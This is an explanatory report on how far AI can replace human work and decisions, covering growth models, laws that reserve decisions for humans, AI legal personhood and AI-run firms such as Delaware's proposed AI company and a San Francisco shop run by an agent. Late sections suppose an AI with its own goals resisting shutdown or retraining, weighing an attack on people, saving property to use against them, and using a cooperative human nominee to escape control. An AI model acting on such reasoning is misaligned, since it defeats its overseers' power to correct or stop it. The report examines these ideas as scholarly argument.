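Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, doubt that workers would benefit. Today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy without AI reveals little about the move from here to full automation. They point to evidence that wages fall when automation takes over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how society divides income, and workers might then receive less than their work is worth.

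Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power can replace people in every task. Sports fans, for example, want to watch human athletes struggle and win, which a machine can't supply however well it plays. Restrepo answers this kind of objection by asking whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. That is persuasive where people care about the result, but less so where they care who does the work, as someone who wants a human judge would. Such tasks may not matter much for growth, since Thompson and colleagues accept that the economy could keep growing without automating them.

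### What divides the two models

Neither model provides evidence on whether any essential task will stay human. Restrepo assumes none will, and Jones and Tonetti picked 3% to illustrate one possibility. Past data can't show whether 3% is right, because their three paths stay together for so long. The fast simulation and Restrepo's long-run economy could be two stages of the same future.

Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), but Restrepo's final result hardly does, since it holds for many ways of combining tasks. The elasticity affects how much a remaining human task reduces output, but that loss is temporary if every essential task is eventually automated. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below one, growth explodes only if machines do every task, whereas automating enough of them can suffice when σ equals one.

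In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to these weak links. Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering for human labour by about 2030, when AI will outperform people at whichever tasks growth needs. Weak links such as energy would remain, but most would not involve people. On this view, growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation in the newer version of Jones and Tonetti's model. The forecast assumes that AI's progress in physical work will follow the same trend as its test scores on cognitive work, which is much less certain than the rest of the argument.

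The models also treat computing power differently. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms spend part of their output on machines, which raises output and lets them buy more machines. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so output in that model grows steadily rather than explosively. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power can keep growing so fast. Microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Rare earth minerals and other materials could also limit growth, even if no human task did.

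Better algorithms might make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models. But automating a task can be technically possible and still too expensive. They cite a study of computer vision that found employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

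### Slow growth can hide fast replacement

AI could take over most decisions without much effect on economic growth. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023. American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year over that period. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, people would do only about 10% of tasks by 2060, and output might still be close to its trend.

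Decision-makers' pay is also a limited part of the economy. If managers, judges, loan officers and others who mainly make decisions account for 10% of its costs, and AI takes over all of their work in unlimited amounts, then with σ at 0.3 output would rise by less than 5%, or about two or three good years of growth. This estimate leaves out any benefit from better decisions, which could be considerable.

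The tasks that people keep may not involve many decisions. EIG quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. For a physician, that 10% might be examining patients and comforting their families, while software chooses the treatment. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work likely to stay human for decades, and only one, negotiating a delicate business deal, is mainly about making choices that bind other people. The others are caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sport.

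In the essay, Jones is more optimistic about human choice, pointing out that computers calculate quickly but people must still decide which hypothesis to test. This may already be less true, as OpenAI's agents presumably make many such choices during their research tasks. Jones also warns that weak links can bring harm sooner than benefits, because damage to a single essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. Slow growth therefore wouldn't guarantee society plenty of time to adapt.

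The economy could also grow fast while people kept making some important decisions. If Restrepo is right that judicial work is supplementary, human judges could go on deciding cases in an economy that computers otherwise run, but only as long as the economy could grow without faster courts. If companies had to wait years for a ruling before they could build anything, judging would become a bottleneck, and they would look for ways around it, such as private arbitration by AI.

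### The reward for removing a human step

The more a human bottleneck costs, the more someone can gain by removing it, so it is hard to believe that people will keep 3% of tasks forever. If they did, nearly all income would eventually go to those tasks, and a company that automated even a few of them could earn an enormous amount. People would keep the tasks only if something other than the difficulty of the work prevented their automation.

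Rising pay can lead to automation even if the technology doesn't improve. Suppose software could do an hour of the physician's reviewing for $300 of computing. The insurer keeps the physician while she earns $180 an hour, but switches to the software if hospitals bid her pay up to $360.

The change is more abrupt when software can't yet do the task at any price. Restrepo shows that people with a scarce skill can then earn far more than the eventual cost of the computing power that would replace them. When AI can do the last task that needed their skill, their pay drops at once to that cost. If the cost were $50 an hour, the physician's pay would fall from $360 to $50. A developer working to automate the review could therefore hope to save the insurer $310 on every hour of it.

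But a high hourly price may not be enough to justify automation. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the fixed cost of training an AI for a task, which makes automation more attractive the more often the task comes up. If training a reviewer cost $30 million and saved $15 on each review, it would pay for itself only after two million reviews. Developers therefore have more reason to automate reviews of ordinary hip fractures than reviews of a rare disease, even if each rare-disease review costs much more.

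Neither Restrepo nor Jones and Tonetti include laws in their models. Where a statute requires a physician's signature, an insurer that wants to stop paying for it has to spend money on getting the statute changed. If the insurer pays for 500,000 reviews a year at $18 each, repeal could save it up to $9 million a year, or twice that if physicians' pay doubled.

How much reason the physicians have to defend the law depends on why their pay is high. If it is high because the law created demand for them, they would lose a lot from repeal and might lobby as hard as the insurer. If it is high because hospitals would pay them just as well, they could work there instead, and the insurer might face little opposition.

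## Which decisions does the law reserve for humans?

Some laws require a person to make the decision, for example when sentencing an offender or, in some American states, denying medical care. Many others require a person to be involved at some point but let software do most of the deciding. If a law requires only a signature, one person may be able to sign thousands of AI decisions a day.

### Five kinds of rule

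In *Human-by-Law*, Rinehart (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, divides the rules that require a human into five kinds:

- **Who may act.** Occupational licences reserve an activity for people whom the state has approved. North Carolina, for example, restricts drone operators from selling maps and models because it regards this as surveying, which takes a licence. A federal court upheld the restriction.
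- **Who must be present.** Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts they operate. American freight trains need a crew of two.
- **Who decides.** Software may recommend, but only a person can make the decision legally valid. In Washington State, for example, only a licensed clinician can deny care as medically unnecessary.
- **Who controls the machine.** Airliners fly on autopilot for much of a journey, but the law still requires a pilot and a copilot.
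- **Who bears responsibility.** Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and securities brokers must supervise their trading algorithms.

Rinehart estimates that around a fifth of jobs need formal certification, but this doesn't measure how much work is safe from AI. A licence usually controls who may offer a service, not how they produce it. A licensed surveyor could let software draw most of a map and sell it under her own name. If AI let one surveyor do the work of ten, the licensing requirement would not protect the other nine jobs. The estimate also leaves out workers whom the law requires but does not license, such as Rhode Island's checkout staff.

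### The new American laws

State legislatures are adding to these rules. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurance decisions. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys American laws and bills that keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must review or approve an automated decision, and sorts them into four grades.

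| Grade | What the law or bill requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Some human involvement | Kentucky's 2025 law on public agencies, where the need for review depends on the risk |
| Worker in command | The worker can reject, change or override the output | A California bill on critical infrastructure |
| More weight for the worker's evaluation | The reviewer gathers evidence independently | A California bill on hiring, firing and promotion |
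| Reserved tasks | Software may not take over named tasks | An Illinois bill on nursing, which covers patient assessments, care plans and triage |

Most of the stricter examples were still bills when Khan wrote in August. Some measures are weaker than any of these grades, requiring companies only to report whether a person took part. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to disclose their use of AI in reviewing requests, according to the National Law Review. Some bills exempt companies from disclosing that AI wrote a healthcare document if a person reviews it. Khan warns that even a cursory review could then become an "escape clause".

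A right to override the software may also do little for workers whose performance targets push them to accept its recommendations. An earlier version of the California infrastructure bill would have banned such targets. Without that ban, an employer could give workers full authority to override the software but set targets that leave them too little time to use it.

Requiring a human to collect independent evidence slows decisions the most, because it repeats work that the software has already done. Suppose the insurer's physician had to spend 20 minutes collecting her own evidence on top of her 6-minute review. With AI doing the other staff's work 100 times faster, a claim would take 26.5 minutes instead of 6.5, and the overall speedup would fall from 9.2 times to 2.3 times.

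### What three of the laws require

Khan's short descriptions of laws in Washington, Texas and Virginia differ from the official texts, and the differences affect how much AI can do.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets physicians, and other licensed health professionals acting within the scope of their licence, deny a request for treatment. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. AI cannot be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or changing care, but it may approve requests. The law took effect on 11 June 2026. Khan mistakenly describes it as a House bill that requires a physician to review any algorithmic denial of a healthcare benefit.

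Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's prior authorization bill, argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have sworn to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The final text is less strict than her position, so an insurer may be able to use someone who costs less than a physician. The insurer also has only three calendar days to answer a standard electronic request, or one if it is urgent. If requests increase, it must find more clinicians or let software approve more requests.

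Khan describes the Texas law as an outright ban on using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. Under the final text, an automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", meaning a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. The law allows software for administrative support and fraud detection, and applies to health plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026.

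An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), would also have stopped software from suggesting a denial or helping to make one. It would have required a Texas-licensed clinician and, if a physician had ordered the care, a physician in a similar specialty. Legislators dropped both provisions. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) nevertheless describes the law as requiring a trained and qualified human reviewer, perhaps because of other parts of the insurance code.

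The final wording could be disputed. Suppose software compares the patient with the broken hip to similar patients and marks the claim as a likely denial, and a physician then agrees. The insurer could call the software administrative support, while the patient could argue that it partly made the decision. If a court sided with the patient, people would again have to do some of the work before the physician's review.

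Khan puts Virginia's law in the weakest grade because it requires only "human involvement". But the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) also requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on matters from pre-trial detention to parole, which reserves those decisions for a person. It does not specify how much the official must do before deciding. The Virginia General Assembly's first draft defined human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving the software's output, but the final law has no such definition. A judge could apparently follow a risk score every time, as long as defendants could raise the objections that the law already permits.

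### Two European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

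The conditions are stricter for health data. A European insurer that wanted software alone to decide the hip claim could not rely on its contract with the patient. It would need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a decision may fall outside it once a person plays a real part. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

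In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will negotiate next with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original Article 22 still applies.

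The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For most of these systems, the article does not require anyone to approve each decision.

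The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities if it is considered disproportionate under European or national law.

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed the start for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which providers and the authorities must make compliant by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring system in November 2027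 and stay outside Article 14 unless the system's design later changed significantly.

### Why capable AI might not make lawyers cheaper

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (AI as Normal Technology newsletter, 2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing rules, opponents with the same tools, and the need for human judges and clients could all keep good AI from making legal work much cheaper, even though that work consists largely of reading and writing.

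American states forbid people without a law licence to apply legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and in some states doing so is a felony. Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI system can break these rules, and that uncertainty alone may discourage companies from offering such a system. LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has faced several lawsuits over unauthorised practice of law since 2011. Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which makes it harder for outside investors to finance a new kind of law firm.

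Even without these rules, clients pay for a result, such as a favourable settlement, which depends partly on what the other side does. Digital search could have made it cheaper for the two sides in a lawsuit to exchange documents, but there were also far more documents to search. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on how digitisation affected total costs is limited.

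A standard model of contests, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how cheaper work can leave costs unchanged. Two sides fight over an amount *V*, and each unit of legal work costs *c*. A side that does *x* units against the other side's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If each side buys more work until another unit would no longer pay for itself, each spends

*c* × *x* = *V*/4

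In a dispute over $1 million, each side spends $250,000 whether a unit of legal work costs $1,000 or $10. At the lower price, the two sides produce 100 times as much work, and each still has an even chance of winning. In practice, page limits and judges' patience would stop the increase sooner. The argument also does not apply to work without an opponent, such as most wills.

The remaining obstacle is the time people need to decide. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges would have to take longer, delegate more or turn cases away. They could also use AI to help them, as courts in Brazil do, but Curl and colleagues think the American Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts. Companies also need time to understand their contracts. American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and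 2016, and even if AI can draft a longer one in seconds, someone at the company still has to work out what the company is agreeing to.

### The case against the licensing rules

Critics argue that these rules protect lawyers from competition and leave many people without help. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form, but it includes terms such as "laches", a defence that the claimant waited too long. When the charity Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, it had to go to court over whether their help was unauthorised legal practice. A federal judge protected the volunteers on free speech grounds, but an appeals court overturned the ruling because the judge had used the wrong legal test.

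Tullock's model supports the critics here. In the model, if one side's legal work costs a tenth as much as the other's, that side wins ten times out of eleven. Debt collectors already file lawsuits cheaply and in bulk, so giving defendants an AI lawyer would make the contest more equal before it led to an arms race.

It would also give the courts more to do. Americans faced about 4 million debt lawsuits in 2013. If 70% of defendants did not respond, about 2.8 million cases went uncontested. If AI helped half of those defendants respond, the courts would have 2.6 million contested cases instead of 1.2 million. Relaxing licensing rules could therefore reveal a shortage of judges.

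The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield blames the rules on law firm ownership for much of the cost of legal help. In a 2017 survey, lawyers serving individuals and small businesses charged $260 an hour but collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. They spent much of the rest finding clients and handling administration, which a larger business could do more efficiently. Hadfield estimates that such a business could charge $30 to $50 an hour. AI could reduce the same overheads without giving legal advice, so part of the saving doesn't require changing the rules.

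The best argument for licensing is that clients often cannot tell good legal advice from bad, even afterwards. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints about a programme that lets businesses operate under looser rules. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out any bad advice that clients did not recognise.

### Letting AI act without a professional

So far, few reforms let an AI replace the licensed professional. Utah's programme can waive the rules on both ownership and unauthorised practice, but the number of participating businesses fell from 39 to 11 between 2022 and 2025, after the state's supreme court tightened the entry requirements. In Arizona the number rose from 19 to 136. However, Arizona's reform removed limits on ownership and fee-sharing, which makes an AI law firm easier to finance but does not allow the AI to practise law. Seven states have created a new tier of human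 legal professionals below lawyers.

Joseph Avery and co-authors propose letting anyone, including an AI system, provide any legal service except representing a client in court. Private arbitration might also allow AI to decide disputes in place of a human judge. Two scholars argue that federal law already permits AI arbitrators, while another argues that it does not, because the statute uses human pronouns for arbitrators.

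Medicine has moved slightly further toward letting software make decisions. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state and the federal drug regulator both allowed it.

### When a signature is enough

One test of whether a rule binds the decision is whether a person could comply by approving whatever the software recommends without reading it. In Washington, a clinician who denied care this way would break the law, because the statute requires her to evaluate the case. The California employment bill would also prohibit this by requiring independent evidence. European data protection authorities treat a token approval as no human involvement, so Article 22 would still apply.

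Elsewhere, the same behaviour might be legal. Virginia's law specifies who must make the decision but doesn't set a minimum amount of thought they must give it. An officer who signs a company's filing without reading it has still signed it, although the risk of personal liability gives her a reason to read it. Licences and staffing rules mostly don't regulate the content of the decision. Article 14 will require that someone be able to intervene, but that person may never do so.

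The strictest rules tend to cover decisions that hurt someone, such as a denial, a dismissal or a prison sentence. An insurer in Washington can therefore let AI approve most claims, and so make most of its decisions, without breaking the law.

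## Can an AI own property, sign contracts and run a company?

No American state lets an AI system own property or make a contract in its own name, but an AI can run most of the business of a company owned by a person or another company. The barrier therefore does little to stop a firm from replacing its managers with AI, though it greatly limits an AI acting for itself.

### What legal standing provides

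Humans and companies are legal persons, meaning they have legal standing. This is why a company can own a building. Software is not a legal person, so if an AI agent earned $10,000 online, the money would belong to whoever held the account that received it. If the account holder refused to spend it as the agent instructed, the agent could not sue.

An AI agent can still make contracts for the person or company using it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract that binds their users even if no person reviewed the terms. An insurer could therefore let an agent order medical records without anyone at the insurer signing for them, and the insurer would owe the money.

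Responsibility works the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a complaint from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

### A company with no members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might already let software control a company without any person behind it. The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and usually don't have to pay its debts. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but LLC law leaves most questions of management to an operating agreement, which is a contract that the members write themselves. Bayern's method has three steps:

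1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person resigns, leaving a company that has no members but still has its operating agreement.

The company, not the software, would be the legal person, but the software would decide what the company bought, sold and signed.

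LLC laws usually dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change this rule under the model law that many states have copied. The lawyer Matthew Scherer and others have disputed this reading. A court could reasonably decide that legislators meant the 90 days to cover a gap between owners, for example after a death, and not to allow a company that would never have an owner again. Bayern also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so each would have a member, though not a human one.

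If the software running a company like this started losing money or breaking the law, no member could replace it or amend the agreement. Creditors could still sue and seize the company's assets, but once those were gone they would have nobody else to pursue. The courts have apparently not yet had to decide whether the method works.

### What Manfred's developer did

On 1 May 2026, Justice Conder, the developer of a service called ClawBank, announced that an AI agent named Manfred had set up its own company. This is the best-known attempt by an AI to form one. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), the agent filled in the federal form for an employer identification number (a company's tax number), opened a federally insured bank account and created a cryptocurrency wallet, and no human signed the founding documents. JBizNews reports that it was an Ohio company.

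These are mostly the developer's own claims, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* presents them that way. The accounts also conflict. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, writes that Conder "filled a form" and ClawBank's software then handled the company registration, the tax number and the account. It is unclear which person signed for the company or guaranteed anything on its behalf.

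The ordinary rules suggest that a person was involved. The tax form requires a "responsible party", who must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body, and a signature under penalty of perjury. American banks must also identify the people who own or control a business when it first opens an account. For example, the published terms of Increase (2026), a banking technology company, make business accounts subject to these checks. An agent could fill in the forms, but it would still have to enter a person's details.

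Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) includes a similar case, in which a user describes giving an agent one short instruction to open a business account with the financial company Meow. The agent did everything until it reached the verification documents, which the user had to approve. The user's part took a few minutes, but the agent could not have opened the account without it. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* advertises company formation on the same basis.

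### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a type of company that an AI must manage, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). The AI would run the business day to day and keep a signed record of every action it took. If the company lost its AI manager, its owner would have to run it temporarily and appoint another AI within 30 days.

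An AIC could do any lawful business except banking, but only in a 30-month supervised trial. Companies could apply for exemptions from particular state rules, including licensing requirements, but the agency in charge of a rule could refuse. A state official could suspend a company or order it to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was about to break the law or harm the state's interests. The owner could appeal to the committee supervising the trial, but the draft bars ordinary judicial review.

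The draft also seems to confine the trial to business between organisations. It allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC could apparently sell bookkeeping to a restaurant, for example, but not to an individual.

Each AIC would have exactly one member, and the draft gives that member a good deal of power:

| Question | Who decides under the draft |
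|---|---|
| What should the company buy, sell or sign? | The AI manager |
| Should it pay out profits? | Either the AI or the member |
| Should it sue somebody? | The member only |
| Should the AI be retrained? | The member |
| Should the company close? | The member, and in some cases a court or state official |

The draft blocks both of Bayern's routes. A company without a member dissolves, whatever its operating agreement says, and one AIC cannot be the member of another. However, the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, which might also leave its decisions to software. During the trial, the member must be a Delaware organisation of some kind. The draft also requires a human representative whom the company's registered agent can contact.

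*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by two of the proposal's sponsors, describes the company as able to sue "at the agent's direction". But under the draft, only the company's member (its owner) can start a lawsuit in its name. If a supplier cheated the company, its AI manager would have to persuade the owner to sue.

### Would anyone pay for the damage?

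John Nay is the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that autonomous software will do business whether or not the law is ready, and that a registered company gives injured parties someone to sue and a record to examine. They expect the activity to move offshore if it has no legal home in America. Nay had earlier co-written an essay in *Science* arguing that several states' laws did not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge, so the proposal is partly a response to the possibility Bayern described.

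The draft presumes that an AI intended its own acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. This would help people who sue, because a machine's intent is often hard to prove. A business deceived by an AIC, for example, would not need to show what was going on inside the model.

The accountability argument is weaker for agents with a known owner. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, mentioned Morgan Stanley's decision to give AI agents access to trading platforms and warned that nobody was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong. But if Morgan Stanley's own agent makes a bad trade, the other side can sue Morgan Stanley, just as the passenger could pursue Air Canada. Anonymous agents do create an accountability gap, but their owners have little reason to volunteer for a supervised trial.

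The owners would gain protection from liability, which the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described to Spotlight Delaware as the incentive for taking part. The member would have to put in enough cash at the start and keep the company "adequately capitalized". If the company met that standard when it acted, the member would not be liable merely because the AI was the member's tool. The protection would end if the member used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. A person could still sue over the member's own conduct.

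How much protection this gives depends on how a court reads two parts of the draft together. Suppose the state sets the minimum capital at $100,000, and an AIC with $300,000 in assets and no debts causes $5 million of damage. Under one part, the member is not liable for the debt because the AIC had enough capital when it acted, so the victims share $300,000, or six cents per dollar lost. But the other part requires the member to keep the company's assets above its liabilities plus the minimum, and lets creditors enforce that duty. If a court applies that duty here, the member must add just over $4.8 million and gets almost no protection. Even then, the member could be an LLC with limited assets of its own, although it would have to prove that it had enough capital when it applied.

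Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the plan's protection looked too generous and that its supporters had not properly justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI, but also noted another legal scholar, Ann Lipton, doubted the protection would work.

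James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states may do and, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, complained of a lack of transparency. The draft gives some grounds for that complaint. It exempts records that companies submit to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law, so journalists and competitors could not demand a copy of an AIC's log, though regulators could read it.

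The governor's office was reviewing the letter in late October. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that nobody had introduced the draft bill as of 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it next year, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

Delaware also has a financial interest in allowing AICs. Companies registered there pay more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of the state's revenue. At the proposed $1,000 a year each, 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million, or 0.5% of that sum. But because AICs would cost almost nothing to run, they could far outnumber companies with human managers.

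### States that deny AI personhood

Other states have instead passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the natural environment. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Accounts disagree on whether Tennessee has too. These laws prevent an AI from owning a house in its own name, which was already impossible. They do not obviously prevent an LLC from owning the house and letting an AI manage it, because the LLC is the legal person.

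Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, addresses that gap. It would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company and void any such appointment. It would also bar them from owning property, including land, patents and financial accounts. If Manfred's company is registered in Ohio, the bill would stop Manfred from being its official manager. It would do less to stop a human manager from approving everything Manfred suggested.

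A state's ban on AI managers also has limited reach, because a single state that allows them can undermine it unless Congress intervenes. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed when they decide who may manage it. An Ohio shopkeeper who wanted an AI manager could form the company in Delaware, if Delaware allowed it, and argue that Ohio's rule on managers did not apply. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that competition between states for company registrations would make software-controlled companies hard to stamp out.

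### The case for giving AI some rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that the law should let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They argue for this more to protect humans than to be fair to the machines. They consider an AI that is capable enough to pursue its own goals, which conflict with people's. People have reason to switch it off or retrain it, and it has reason to resist before they can. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by striking first whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace.

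Trade could give an AI a reason not to attack people, because an attack would destroy the gains from future deals. Suppose an AI would gain $10 million from attacking first, and could instead earn $1 million a year by working for people. If it expects the work to last more than ten years, it does better by trading (ignoring interest). But it needs to be confident that people will pay, and without legal standing it could finish the work and have no way to collect.

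The argument relies on people having something the AI wants. If machines came to supply their own power, repairs and computing, the AI might gain only $100,000 a year from trading with people, and it would need to expect a century of peace to make the same choice. The bargain may therefore be weakest once AI no longer depends on people, which is when people would need it most. Property rights would also let an AI save money it could use against people if the peace failed. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be more useful during a long period when AI systems were capable but still depended on human labour and human-owned machines.

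### What a willing human can supply

Most of the legal barrier disappears if one person agrees to own a company on paper and let an AI run it. This person, a nominee, is openly the human owner that Bayern tried to do without. The nominee forms an LLC, passes the bank's checks and signs the few documents that need a human signature. The LLC then owns the property and makes the contracts that the AI chooses. An AI agent already manages a shop in San Francisco without any special type of company.

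Nominees would probably be cheap. Suppose a nominee expects a 1% chance each year of having to pay $50,000 personally, and spends two hours a year on paperwork, valuing her time at $50 an hour. She would need about $600 a year to break even, which is 0.4% of the $150,000 a firm would save on a manager's salary. Many people could do the job, so nominees, like the insurer's physicians, would have little power to ask for more. Delaware's draft might lower the price further by reducing the nominee's risk, and it sets no limit on how many AICs one member can own.

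The cost rises when the nominee has to take real responsibility. A landlord or lender may want a personal guarantee, and someone who guarantees a $2 million loan will want to know what the AI is doing with it. Hiding from a bank who controls a company can also be a crime. So a nominee who signs for hundreds of companies without looking at them may be cheap only until the first serious investigation.

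An AI pursuing its own goals would have a harder problem, because the nominee could close the company and keep what was left, and the AI could not sue her. It might choose somebody who shared its aims, or make the arrangement profitable enough that she never wanted to end it, but it would still depend on her cooperation. A business owner who uses AI to replace managers doesn't have this problem, because the AI works for the person who can stop it.

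The insurer deciding the hip claim is already a company with its own bank accounts and contracts, so it doesn't need a nominee and can let software send the approvals and make the payments. In Washington State, it would still need a licensed clinician for the denials, whatever the software's legal status.

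## Does AI still need people to act in the physical world?

AI still needs people for most physical work, but it can increasingly decide what those people do. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the patient with the broken hip could manage the stairs at home. Software can't visit the house, but it can book a physiotherapist, tell her what to measure, and then decide the claim itself using her report.

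Physical work and decision-making don't always separate this neatly. If the physiotherapist reports that the staircase has fourteen steps and no rail, she has supplied a fact, but if she reports that the patient would be unsafe there, she has made part of the decision. An AI that hires someone for physical work may therefore be relying on their judgement too.

### A shop run by an AI agent

In April 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, the prices, the opening hours and the stock, which included books, candles, prints and games.

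Luna has no body, so it hired people to do physical work. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they finished. It then advertised for shop staff and interviewed 20 candidates by phone. Some got an offer after about three minutes, the founders said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), while Luna rejected others with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in a shop. The founders say they watched the hiring without intervening.

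Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports. That is close to true of the stock and the hiring, but less so of other matters:

| Task | Who decided | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the shop | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Choosing products and prices | Luna | Luna placed orders and staff ran the shop |
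| Decorating | Luna | Painters and a contractor |
| Hiring | Luna | Luna held the interviews and Andon Labs became the formal employer |
| Dismissing a worker | Luna recommended it and Andon Labs approved it | Andon Labs |

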